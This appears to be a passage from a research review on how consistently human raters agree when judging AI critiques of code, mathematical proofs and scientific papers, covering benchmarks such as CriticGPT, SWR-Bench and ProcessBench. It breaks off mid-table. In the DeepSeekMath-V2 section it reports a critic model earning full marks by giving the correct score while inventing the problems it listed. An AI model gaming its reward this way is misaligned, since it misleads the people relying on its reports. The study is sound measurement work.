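### Agreement on different questions about the same critiques

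McAleese and colleagues report agreement in two bar charts without printed values, so the order of the bars is more reliable than any values read off them. One chart shows Krippendorff's alpha for four of the form's questions, all answered about critiques of code with inserted bugs. Alpha is clearly higher for whether a critique caught the inserted bug than for whether it was comprehensive, hallucinated a problem or contained a nitpick.

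The researchers suggest that contractors agreed more about the known bug because that question is more objective. This can't be the full explanation, since whether a reported problem exists is also a matter of fact. The amount of work involved probably matters more, because ruling out a hallucinated problem means checking every criticism against the code. CriticGPT's critiques commented on four passages on average. Someone with an independent 5% chance of misjudging each comment would judge all four correctly only 81% of the time, and one mistake can change the answer.

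Judging some comments also requires specialist knowledge. One of the programs in the paper encrypts a message but throws away the authentication tag, a short code that would let the recipient detect tampering. CriticGPT pointed this out and warned that the program's encryption library could be confused with an older, insecure one that uses the same name, depending on what is installed on the computer. McAleese and colleagues write that at least one of the comments on this program describes a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. Contractors who had never used these libraries could easily have chosen different comments.

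Nitpicks cause disagreement even when everybody understands the code. Another program in the paper should open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checks only whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`, so it would also allow `/safedir2/notes.txt`. CriticGPT's critique identified this security flaw, but also listed as a problem that the program opens files only for reading. The person who requested the program had not mentioned writing to files. One contractor might call this second point a nitpick, another a hallucinated problem and a third a reasonable suggestion.

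The spread of answers may also have affected alpha. Suppose alpha uses squared differences, and two contractors answer the question about the known bug only with 1 or 7, each half the time. If they give opposite answers on 10% of critiques, alpha is 0.8. If they use only 3 and 5 for comprehensiveness, again equally often, and differ on 25% of critiques, alpha is 0.5, even though their answers are never more than two points apart. Estimating how much of the gap in the chart comes from this effect would require the distribution of answers.

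### Does the reference cause the agreement?

The other chart shows pairwise preference agreement, with ties broken at random. Agreement was low on ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings, where contractors had no known flaw to refer to. It was much higher on code with inserted bugs, where they could read a description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues conclude that a clearly identified bug helps contractors judge more consistently.

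This is plausible, but the sets of code differed in other ways too. The chart also includes a set of code with naturally occurring bugs that contractors had found during ChatGPT's training.

| | Ordinary low-rated code | Detected bugs | Inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the flaw | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Contractor |
| Description shown to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| How examples were chosen | Sample of low-rated answers | A contractor had described a clear issue | A critic was meant to miss the bug at least once in three attempts |
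| Severity | Not reported | Lower | Higher |
| Difficulty for people | Not reported | Easier to find | Harder to find |

The severity of a problem could raise agreement by itself. If a bug would delete a user's files, most programmers will prefer the critique that mentions it, whether or not they were told about it beforehand. They have less reason to agree when the worst problem is a slightly slow loop.

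The way contractors chose the inserted bugs may matter as much. They were meant to choose bugs that critics would catch only some of the time, so many pairs probably consisted of one critique that caught the bug and one that didn't. Suppose that contractors agree on 90% of such pairs and on 60% of all others. Overall agreement would then be 75% if half of the pairs were of this kind and 63% if a tenth were, even though the contractors are equally consistent in both cases.

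Contractors who had a reference also used a different form, which required them to record whether each critique caught the bug. This probably made them give catching the bug more weight in their overall rating. In the earlier example, the teacher preferred critique B because critique A contained a false claim. If the teacher had first read a description of the shared-list bug and confirmed that only A mentioned it, they might well have chosen A. The reference would then have produced agreement by changing what raters valued, even though the teacher already knew about the bug.

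McAleese and colleagues write that comparisons with a reference description had better agreement than ratings without one, for both inserted and detected bugs. The detected bugs were less severe than the inserted ones, so the severity of the inserted bugs can't explain the better agreement on the detected ones. But the detected bugs had been selected because somebody had already written a good description of a clear problem, and clear problems are probably easier to agree about.

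The paper does not report a direct test, in which two groups of contractors would judge the same critiques of the same code but only one group would see the description. The description probably contributes to agreement, because even when the code and critiques were identical, contractors agreed most on the question about the known bug. How much it contributes to agreement on overall quality is unknown.

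### Critics trained without inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons from unmodified code, where contractors agreed less. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs. The researchers suspect that low agreement produced a worse reward model, the model that predicts contractors' rankings.

They present this only as a suspicion, and the evidence for it is limited. GPT-4 graded the critics in this experiment, using the questions that contractors had answered elsewhere, and the paper includes no human evaluation of these critics. Leaving out the inserted bugs also changed much more than the level of agreement, because it removed the hardest examples in the data and the contractors' descriptions of those bugs. Based on the lengths given in the paper, there were about 7,300 examples with inserted bugs and 5,700 without, so unless the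 researchers replaced the missing examples, the critics also lost more than half of their training examples.

One could isolate the effect of agreement by keeping the inserted-bug data and randomly reversing some of the contractors' preferences until agreement fell to the level for unmodified code. If a critic trained on the altered data did just as badly, low agreement would be enough to explain the poor performance.

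The version of CriticGPT that used only reinforcement learning, without an added search for better critiques, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs it was trained on. So although ratings that contractors agree on may be easier to learn from, the critic may learn to look mainly for one kind of bug if that agreement depends on choosing that kind.

### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

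A second contractor downgraded 6% of ChatGPT's "flawless" answers without a critique, but 24% of those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Most of these answers contained no code. Selection could explain some of the gap, because CriticGPT may have flagged answers that a second contractor would have downgraded anyway. But even if it flagged every such answer, selection alone could produce the 24% only if CriticGPT flagged no more than a quarter of all the answers. If it flagged half of them, selection could account for 12% at most. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of the answers CriticGPT flagged.

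Saunders and colleagues found results in the same direction and avoided this problem by assigning contractors to work with or without AI help on the same summaries. Contractors without help found something to criticize in 54% of model-written summaries, compared with 78% for contractors with help. Nobody checked whether the additional criticisms of these summaries were valid. The researchers did check criticisms of the misleading summaries, and about the same share were valid with and without help, so persuasion probably doesn't explain the entire increase.

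But critiques don't always improve people's judgment. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. One solution in each pair passed the contest's tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers think this was because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, while the critic had only one attempt at each solution and could not spot the resulting bugs.

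### Fixing the value of a criticism in advance

CriticGPT's contractors had to decide for themselves how many false alarms a real bug was worth. OpenAI made that decision for its later code reviewer, which is part of its coding agent Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment and give a formula for the value of a comment. Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct:

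value = *p* × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The comment is then worth making if its chance of being correct is above 21%. If it would save only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. Trębacz also co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, which left open what the right balance was. Trębacz and colleagues call their own choice "an opinionated guess" and let each team change it through written instructions.

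A formula like this can set how much a false alarm should count, but raters still have to decide whether a comment is a false alarm and how much it would save. Trębacz and colleagues had people identify incorrect and high-impact comments but published no agreement figures for these judgments. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of them agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

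## Code reviews checked against the changes developers made

In the CriticGPT study, contractors judged critiques against bugs that other contractors had inserted. Researchers can also take known flaws from real code reviews. On sites such as GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a program by opening a pull request, which colleagues review before accepting the change. Reviewers point out problems, the developer revises the code, and the site stores both the comments and the revisions. Researchers can extract a list of problems from this record, ask an AI model to review the original code, and have raters decide whether the AI's review identified each problem.

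Raters again have a written reference, but this one lists flaws that reviewers actually raised. Reviewers miss things, so the list may be incomplete.

### Agreeing on the list of known problems

Zeng and colleagues built SWR-Bench from 12 popular open-source Python projects. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the history of each pull request three times and listed the problems that reviewers had raised and the developer had fixed. The researchers kept only the pull requests for which the three lists were consistent, and removed any where a later bug fix showed that the reviewers had missed something.

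Five graduate students checked 2,000 of the remaining pull requests, two working independently on each. They decided whether each entry was correct and which of 11 types of problem it belonged to, and filtered out pull requests that had only trivial problems. Their kappa was 0.66 before they settled their disagreements through discussion. The finished benchmark contains 500 pull requests with an average of 1.9 known problems each, and 500 with none.

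A kappa of 0.66 is not very high given how much easier the researchers had made the task. The students were correcting a draft, which tends to pull two people toward the same answer, and the consistency check had already removed the pull requests on which the model gave inconsistent answers. Zeng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguous review discussions. A comment such as "do we need this?" may be a request to delete some code or just a question.

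Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, report a higher kappa, 0.87, for a similar task. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, uses pull requests that went through several rounds of review. Two developers with more than five years' experience checked each set of model-written problem descriptions, including whether each problem had been fixed by the end of each round. Some of the difference may be because these raters had more experience than the students and didn't have to exclude trivial problems.

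Most entries on such lists concern matters such as how the code is organized or whether it has enough tests, rather than bugs. In SWR-Bench, only 31.8% of the known problems concern what the program does. One reviewer may ask for a different approach where another would accept the code as it is. Whether a problem belongs on the list is therefore partly a quality question, although whether an AI review mentions it is still a flaw question.

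### Three questions in one study

Zeng and colleagues collected human judgments to test whether a language model could do the matching. Three experts read 100 AI-written reviews, recorded whether each known problem had been caught, and classified the problems by type. A second experiment, also with three experts, produced the 1,000 pairwise comparisons.

| Question | Material | Form of answer | Kappa between people |
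|---|---|---|---|
| Did the review hit the known problem? | 100 reviews | Yes or no | At least 0.71 |
| What type of problem is it? | The same 100 reviews | 11 types | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Which review is better? | 1,000 pairs of reviews | Choice from a pair | 0.56 to 0.63 |

For hits, Zeng and colleagues report agreement of 0.71 to 0.87 across all pairs, whether two people, two models or one of each. The 0.87 is between two versions of Gemini. Any two experts must have reached at least 0.71, which is more than any two experts reached when choosing the better review.

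The prevalence effect can't explain this gap. In the study's main comparison, AI reviews caught 11% to 28% of the known problems. If the experts answered "yes" for 20% of the known problems, a kappa of 0.71 would require them to agree on about 91% of them. For the pairs, a kappa of 0.56 to 0.63 means the experts agreed on 78% to 81%, assuming the order within each pair was random. The gap in raw agreement is probably at least as large as the gap in kappa suggests.

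Sampling error is a more serious concern. If the 100 reviews came equally from pull requests with and without known problems, they involved only about 95 known problems. The 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.71 would then run from about 0.52 to 0.89, which includes the whole range of kappas for preferences. The preference kappas are more precise, to within about 0.05. Each experiment also had only three raters, so one unusually strict rater would affect two of the three pairs of raters.

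Agreement on the type of problem overlaps with agreement on the other two questions. Experts can understand a problem the same way but label it differently. If a function fails on an empty list, for example, one expert may call this a logic error and another a missing check.

The experts also agreed about preferences more often than people did in the studies of summaries (about 75%) and general critiques (about 61%). They may have been judging largely by how many known problems each review caught. When Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash prefer the review that caught more known problems and raised fewer false alarms, its choices matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.62, almost as well as the experts matched one another. When the same model instead scored each review's quality from 1 to 10, kappa was only 0.31 to 0.45. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether the experts had the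 list of known problems when they chose. If they did, the list may have influenced what they valued, as the bug descriptions may have done for CriticGPT's contractors.

### Partial matches

A critique may identify only part of a known problem, or point to the right line of code but misstate what is wrong with it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LAURA*, allowed for this by using a four-level scale to test LAURA, a system that writes review comments. Four developers compared its output with human reviewers' comments on the same code.

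- "Instrumental" comments fully match the human review and contain no obvious errors.
- "Helpful" comments match it partly.
- "Uncertain" comments raise something else without any apparent error.
- "Misleading" comments contradict the human review or offer nothing useful.

In one example, a developer changed how a C++ program creates a string. The human reviewer warned that the new version could cut the string short and suggested adding tests. One version of LAURA made both points, which counted as "instrumental". Another gave the warning but didn't mention tests, which counted as "helpful". An older system simply approved the change, which counted as "misleading".

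The developers rated comments by five systems on 96 code changes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. They had first rated comments on another 32 changes together and discussed how to apply the scale. People who had only read the definitions would probably have agreed less, because the definitions leave room for interpretation. For example, a comment that identifies every problem may be either "instrumental" or "helpful", depending on whether the rater considers its errors obvious.

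How a study counts partial answers can also change its main result. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), people judged whether each of 150 comments by 11 review tools identified a real problem. They gave an unqualified "yes" to only 36. The researchers also counted 55 "partial" answers as real problems because the raters explained that their doubts came from other changes in the same pull request, such as code the developer revised after the tool commented. This raised the share of comments counted as identifying real problems from 24% to 61%.

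Requiring evidence can make matching stricter. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of files that contain instructions for AI coding agents. Two people independently decided whether each AI review covered the concerns that human reviewers had raised. To count a concern as covered, they had to quote a passage that raised the same concern in the same direction. The passage could use different wording or propose a different fix, but praise or a neutral description didn't count. Raters may still disagree about whether two concerns are the same, but the quotation shows what they disagree about.

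### Ratings without a reference

Evaluators can agree closely without a reference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation*, tested RevAgent, which uses several specialized models to write a review comment. Two outside developers with more than five years of Java experience rated comments from RevAgent and four other systems on the same 100 code changes. The study gave them no reference so that they could accept reasonable comments that the human reviewer hadn't made. Their kappa was 0.74.

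This single figure covers three scores, each from 1 to 5, for readability, accuracy and whether the comment fit the intended category of problem, so it can't show whether the evaluators agreed more about accuracy than about readability. The accuracy score also combines a question about flaws with one about quality, because it covers both incorrect suggestions and vagueness.

Large differences between the systems probably raised agreement between the evaluators. One system, CodeAgent, averaged 1.3 for accuracy, compared with 3.6 for RevAgent. In one case, its output was an apology for being unable to write a manual, which nearly anyone would give the lowest score. If two evaluators agree on 72% of the comments by the other four systems and use all five scores equally often, their kappa is 0.65. Adding a fifth system with as many comments as each of the others, all of which both evaluators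 give a 1, raises kappa to 0.71, even though their scores for the other comments haven't changed.

### Agreement with a model

Some papers report high "inter-rater agreement" that isn't agreement between people. For example, *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports kappa values of 0.86 to 1.00 between human labels and those of GPT-5.1. Two of its authors produced the human labels by classifying 200 review comments, and a third resolved their disagreements.

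Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, followed a similar procedure with 100 comments written by human reviewers. Two authors rated the comments and resolved their differences through discussion. Kappa between their agreed ratings and those of a Llama model ranged from 0.64 for clarity to 1.00 for civility. The perfect score for civility means very little because about 99% of comments in the full dataset are civil, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one uncivil comment.

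A model's agreement with answers that raters settled by discussion can be much higher than the raters' original agreement with each other. Suppose that half of a set of criticisms are true, and that two people each judge 80% of them correctly, making their mistakes independently. They agree on 68%, for a kappa of 0.36. If they then discuss every disagreement and always find the right answer, their settled answers are 96% correct. A model that judges 95% correctly, with mistakes independent of theirs, would match those answers 91% of the time, for a kappa of 0.83. Someone who mistook that 0.83 for agreement between people would greatly overestimate how consistent a single rater is.

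MCR-Bench similarly gives no figure for how often developers agreed with one another about which known problems an AI review had found. Four senior developers recorded this for a sample of reviews. Zheng and colleagues compared these records with the verdicts of three AI judges and found weighted kappas of 0.67 to 0.73. Their kappa of 0.87 applies only to the list of known problems.

Leaving out difficult cases can also raise the agreement rate. When *CodeReviewBench* compared human and automated matching, the two agreed on 95 of 111 decisions, or 86%, with a kappa of 0.71. The 111 decisions exclude 14 cases in which the human rater was uncertain. If all of those counted as disagreements, agreement would be 76%. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports 78.7% agreement between two AI judges, so its figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

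*CR-Bench-v2* is more informative because it reports both how often the model agreed with the experts and how often the experts agreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority verdict of the three experts on 71.7% of comments, while pairs of those experts agreed on 48% to 75%. But a majority verdict is usually easier to match than one person's answer, because it removes some individual mistakes.

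### True problems missing from the record

The main weakness of this design is that a list of known problems can't show that a criticism is false. In SWR-Bench, every criticism that matches nothing on the list counts as a false positive. Suppose a human reviewer of the earlier `n_lists` function asked only for it to be moved to another file. Critique A's true point about the shared list and its false point about a crash would both count as false positives, because neither is on the list. Two raters would easily agree that the critique matched nothing on the list, even though it found the most serious bug in the code.

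High agreement on hits therefore shows that raters can consistently compare a critique with a list, but not that they can tell whether a criticism is true, which is often what a developer most needs to know.

Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by removing pull requests with bugs that someone fixed later, but this doesn't help with bugs that nobody has found. They also sorted 100 of the supposed false positives by cause. The most common cause was that the tool had misunderstood the surrounding code, which accounted for 48%. Another 16% were vague or impossible to act on, which makes them unhelpful but not necessarily false. None of the named categories covers real problems that the reviewers missed, and only 3% of the comments fell under "other".

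Other studies suggest that the record leaves out a lot. LAURA's evaluation labeled a comment "uncertain" if it raised something outside the human review and had no apparent error. The share of these comments ranged from 57% for the best system to 81% for the weakest. Zhang and colleagues used this label because they couldn't know every project well enough to say whether its developers would have accepted the suggestion. On SWR-Bench pull requests with known problems, one of the best tools had a precision of 30% to 44%. Precision here is roughly the share of a tool's criticisms that matched the list of known problems. Human raters for *CodeReviewBench*, who judged comments directly, found that 61% identified real problems. The tools and code were different, so this comparison is rough, but it is consistent with many unmatched criticisms being true.

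Checking the human comments for errors reveals little about how many problems the reviewers overlooked. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* describes a check of 1,987 substantive comments that removed only 25 as false, so the reviewers were nearly always right about the problems they did raise.

*AACR-Bench* (2026) calls this "Incomplete Issue Annotation" and tries to correct it by adding criticisms written by several AI models to those from human reviewers, removing duplicates and then verifying the combined list. With the longer list, fewer valid criticisms should be counted as false alarms. But the list may favor tools that resemble the models used to extend it, since problems those models overlook are still more likely to be missing.

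*CR-Bench-v2* finds its known problems by tracing bugs that developers later fixed back to the pull requests that introduced them. These bugs got past the original reviewers, but the method provides only one for each pull request. A commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1% of them, yet AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. To allow for other true problems, raters could also accept a comment as a valid suggestion. The description of the known bug doesn't help a rater decide whether an unrelated suggestion is valid, which probably helps explain why the human experts agreed so much less than those who judged hits in SWR-Bench.

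### Judgments by practising developers

*CR-Bench-v2*, which used expert developers, comes closest to measuring how often working programmers agree about current AI reviews. Its agreement rate of 48% is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, because it is based on only 60 comments.

In an earlier study, *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers from the telecommunications company's own teams to compare pairs of reviews written by four small language models. The developers didn't know which reviews came from the smaller models. The published table contains 22 votes across six comparisons between models. None of the six was unanimous. Four split 2 to 1, one split 3 to 2 and one split 4 to 1.

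If everyone voting on a comparison saw the same two reviews, these results imply that two developers agreed 44% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. There were too few votes to rule out moderate agreement, and the developers may have seen reviews of different code. The models were also weak. In a separate survey, developers complained that some reviews were irrelevant or completely incorrect, and it is hard to choose consistently between two bad reviews.

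*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) instead studies how often developers address AI comments on their own projects. These developers know the code and have to live with the consequences, so their decisions are more realistic than ratings in an experiment. But a developer may ignore a correct comment because fixing the problem isn't worth the time, and a project's history doesn't normally contain a second, independent judgment of the same comment. Researchers could get one by asking another developer on the project to judge a sample of the comments without seeing how the first responded.

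## Agreement about errors in mathematics

People agree almost perfectly about errors in mathematics when they only have to compare a final answer with a reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers this way, and their kappa on the mathematics questions was at least 0.95. Although a step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, people agree much less when they have to find the mistake in a chain of reasoning.

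### Finding the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to identify the first wrong step in each solution written by a language model, or to say that there was none. The experts received a reference solution because they had hesitated when they weren't sure of the correct approach.

Three experts read each solution. If they didn't all give the same answer, a fourth read it, then a fifth if there were still no three matching answers. The researchers lost about 30% of the solutions, mostly because they discarded those on which no three of the five experts agreed. For the solutions they kept, the table shows how often the first three experts all agreed.

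| Problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement fell as the problems got harder. It was also much lower for solutions with an error, partly because there is only one way to say "no error", while the average solution had between five and nine steps to choose from.

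The table overstates the experts' agreement because it leaves out the discarded solutions. The first three experts all agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, but on only about 46% of all the solutions they read. Pairwise agreement among them was 72% to 77% on the remaining solutions and 50% to 64% on all solutions. These figures are ranges because the published counts don't always show how the first three answers split.

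Most of the serious disputes seem to have been about where the error was. When no three of the five experts agreed, at most two had answered "no error", so at least three thought the solution was flawed, and they named at least two different steps. If the researchers had asked only whether each solution contained an error, at least three experts would always have agreed, and the researchers would not have had to discard any solutions for lack of agreement.

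### A step that is true but unproved

Experts can disagree about the first error even when they have all understood the mathematics. Suppose that a model has to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational, and writes:

1. √6 is irrational.
2. Suppose that *r* = √2 + √3 is rational.
3. Squaring gives *r*² = 5 + √6.
4. So √6 = *r*² − 5 is rational, which contradicts step 1.

The square in step 3 should be 5 + 2√6. This slip is easy to repair, because √6 = (*r*² − 5)/2 would also be rational, so the contradiction remains.

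Step 1 is true, but the model hasn't proved it. To prove it, suppose √6 = *p*/*q* in lowest terms. Then *p*² = 6*q*², so *p* is even. Writing *p* = 2*k* gives 2*k*² = 3*q*², so *q* is even too, which is impossible because *p*/*q* is in lowest terms.

An instructor of first-year students may name step 1 as the first error, because showing that a square root is irrational is most of the work in this problem. A number theorist may treat step 1 as a standard fact and name step 3 instead. Both think the solution contains an error and know that √6 is irrational, but their answers would count as a disagreement in ProcessBench. Its definition of an error includes missing "necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity", and the two can reasonably disagree about which justifications are necessary.

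More detailed rules help only up to a point. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of rubric for university-level proofs. The first follows the standards of an undergraduate course, and the second allows a proof to omit steps that are trivial to a specialist. Human graders using the second rubric still routinely deducted 0.5 to 0.75 points out of 1 when a model skipped a central derivation by citing an advanced theorem or adding an assumption.

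In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) told annotators to accept a known result if its conditions were met and the solution applied it correctly. Annotators could also accept a claim such as "Case 2 follows by a similar argument" after checking that it did. Under these rules, Step 1 would probably pass, but Step 4 would not, because every step that depends on an earlier error counts as incorrect.

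### Which error does a critique have to name?

If a critique has to name the first wrong step, an AI critique of this proof that mentions only the slip in step 3 would pass under the number theorist's answer but fail under the instructor's.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on the first error, because models often make a trivial slip before the mistake that ruins the proof. Its experts read the whole proof and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or some extra justification. Both problems in the √6 proof look recoverable. If they are, the proof would count as valid, and a critique that rejected it would be wrong even though the slip is real. The instructor might still call step 1 fatal for assuming the hard part.

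A critique can also name the right step for the wrong reason. If it claims that step 1 is false because √6 is rational, it has picked the instructor's step but described a hallucinated problem. A test that compares only step numbers would count this as a success. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but this fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections failed this stricter check. Another model carried out the check, and its assessments agreed with experts' in 96.7% of cases, which again measures agreement between a model and people rather than among people.

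### Grading whole proofs

The most consistent judgments come from graders who only have to decide whether a proof is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs written by AI models. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. About 10% of the proofs received grades from two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If 43% of the double-graded proofs were correct, as in the full collection, kappa was about 0.80.

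The judges had helped write guidelines on which omissions were acceptable, and these probably settled many disputes like the one over √6. They could also decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. Most of the remaining disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming the judges made mistakes independently. This estimate is probably too low, because judges may overlook the same errors. If both judges also misjudged the same 5% of proofs, each would be wrong about 10% of the time on average.

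Agreement on exact grades is lower, as expected with more possible answers. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% and were within one point on 85%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

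In *IMProofBench* (2025), graders answered several kinds of question about the same research-level proofs, which allows a more direct comparison between them. The results cover 43 problems and 144 comparisons between two graders.

| Question | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does the proof show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Does the proof contain incorrect logic? | 66.7% |
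| How much progress does it make, from 0 to 3? | 56.2% |

Graders agreed about whether a proof contained incorrect logic, a flaw, 66.7% of the time, which was no more often than they agreed about insight, a quality. The two rates differed by two points, which is well within sampling error, and the comparison also depends on how common each answer was. If half the proofs had contained incorrect logic, 66.7% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.33. Specialists might have agreed more often, because these graders knew the problems less well than the people who normally grade them.

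Ambiguity explains only part of the disagreement in *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), in which two mathematics teachers judged students' handwritten work with about 76% agreement and a weighted kappa of 0.45. The paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguity and suggests that a kappa of 0.45 to 0.50 may be near the best possible, because 10 to 20 of the 150 items were reasonably ambiguous. But 76% agreement implies about 36 disagreements, so at least 16 of them concerned items that were not ambiguous. More careful reading could probably have prevented many of those.

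### How discarding disputed items raises agreement

Researchers usually try to resolve disagreements before they publish a data set. *Hard2Verify* used 52 annotators and put each solution through one round of annotation and three rounds of review. The experts in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) discussed any proof on which their grades differed by more than one point. This probably makes the final labels more accurate, but they no longer show how often two people agreed at first.

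Removing disputed items has a stronger effect on measured agreement. Suppose three people each toss a coin to decide whether each of 100 criticisms is true. All three will agree on about 25. A data set containing only those 25 would show perfect agreement even though the labels were random, and a fourth person would match them only about half the time.

Experts do much better than coin flips, but the same selection affects their results. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reviewers marked flawed sentences in arguments written by AI models. Two people independently reviewed nearly all of the arguments about surgery and about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers labeled a sentence "ambiguous" if only one reviewer found a problem with it.

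| Subject | Neither found a problem | Only one did | Both did | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1,306 | 479 | 598 | 80% | 0.56 |
| Lojban | 528 | 308 | 1,102 | 84% | 0.65 |

The 2026 conference version of *FindTheFlaws* leaves out the ambiguous sentences when it tests AI models, which makes sense if the aim is to test them on clear cases. But this guarantees that the two reviewers agree on 100% of the remaining sentences, so their alpha is 1. Readers can still work out the original figures from the published counts.

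*FindTheFlaws* took 187 mathematics problems with worked solutions and used a version of GPT-4 to insert an error into each solution. The researchers then checked that the error was real, that it was at the stated step and that the explanation was accurate. They corrected some cases and removed others, for example because the original solution was too brief to verify, which left 95 problems. This review makes the labels more trustworthy, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent raters. The 2026 version gives an "expert baseline" for locating the first error, but it compares the researchers' labels with answers from an AI model, OpenAI's o3.

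Discarding solutions that experts disagree about also changes the mix of problems in a data set. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions missing from ProcessBench may come from particularly difficult problems. Researchers could check how reliable the remaining labels are by asking new experts to annotate a sample of the solutions. The original experts' agreement can't be used for this check, because the solutions were selected for it.

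### Ratings of the critiques themselves

Two people can agree about a proof and still disagree about a critique of it. The instructor and the number theorist both think step 3 of the √6 proof is wrong. If a critique objects to steps 1 and 3, the instructor may find both objections useful, while the number theorist may call the objection to step 1 a nitpick.

Few studies have measured how far people agree when they judge AI critiques of mathematical work. CriticEval, a benchmark of critiques, includes some mathematical tasks. Yu and colleagues report agreement rates for critiques, but only for mathematics and four other kinds of task combined. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) looks at what teaching assistants think of AI feedback on proofs.

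In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected ratings that come closer to what is needed. They were training a model to list the problems in a proof and score the proof. They noticed that the model could earn full marks by giving the correct score, even if it invented the problems. Mathematical experts therefore rated its critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the problems existed and justified the score. In describing this step, the researchers don't say how often two experts gave the same rating.

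People would probably agree more often about whether a named error is real than about where the first error is. With a critique, they know where to look, which should help them catch the kind of overlooked errors that caused most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus. Shao and colleagues also consider it easier to review reported problems than to find them. But knowing where to look doesn't settle whether a step needed a proof, and AI critics often object that a step lacks one. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. Among these 94, it often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

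## Scientists rating criticisms of research papers

A criticism of a research paper is often harder to check than one of code or a proof. A paper can't be tested by running it, and whether a missing control matters may depend on what researchers in the field accept. The study by Kim and colleagues shows how often specialists agree about such criticisms. The same scientists answered a flaw question and a quality question about the same criticisms, so the answers to the two questions can also be compared fairly directly.

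### How the scientists rated criticisms

The 82 papers came from *Nature* and related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. Each paper already had published human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro also reviewed the papers, each making at most five criticisms per paper. The researchers split the human reviews into single criticisms, which brought the total from humans and AI to 2,960. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating them. Two scientists independently rated every criticism of 27 of the papers, and the agreement figures come from those 27 papers. The scientists worked from written guidelines, without training or a practice round.

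A criticism had to be judged correct before scientists rated its significance, and at least marginally significant before they judged its evidence. The form told them to answer "not correct" if they had any slight doubt about any part of the main point. Significance had three levels:

- "Significant" criticisms were insightful and helpful for improving the paper.
- "Marginally significant" ones, such as corrections of typos, were not directly helpful but still worth keeping in the review.
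- "Not significant" ones were so minor that the review would be better without them.

One criticism of a particle-physics paper shows why the order of the questions matters. GPT-5.2 objected that the authors had not published enough detail for others to reproduce their analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism confirmed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, explaining that CERN keeps them internally and authors aren't expected to share them. On this form, the criticism would count as correct but not significant. Another physicist might mark it incorrect, reasoning that a paper isn't flawed if it follows its field's normal practice. The two would then disagree about correctness even though they agree about the paper and the practice.

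### Correctness compared with significance

| Question | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
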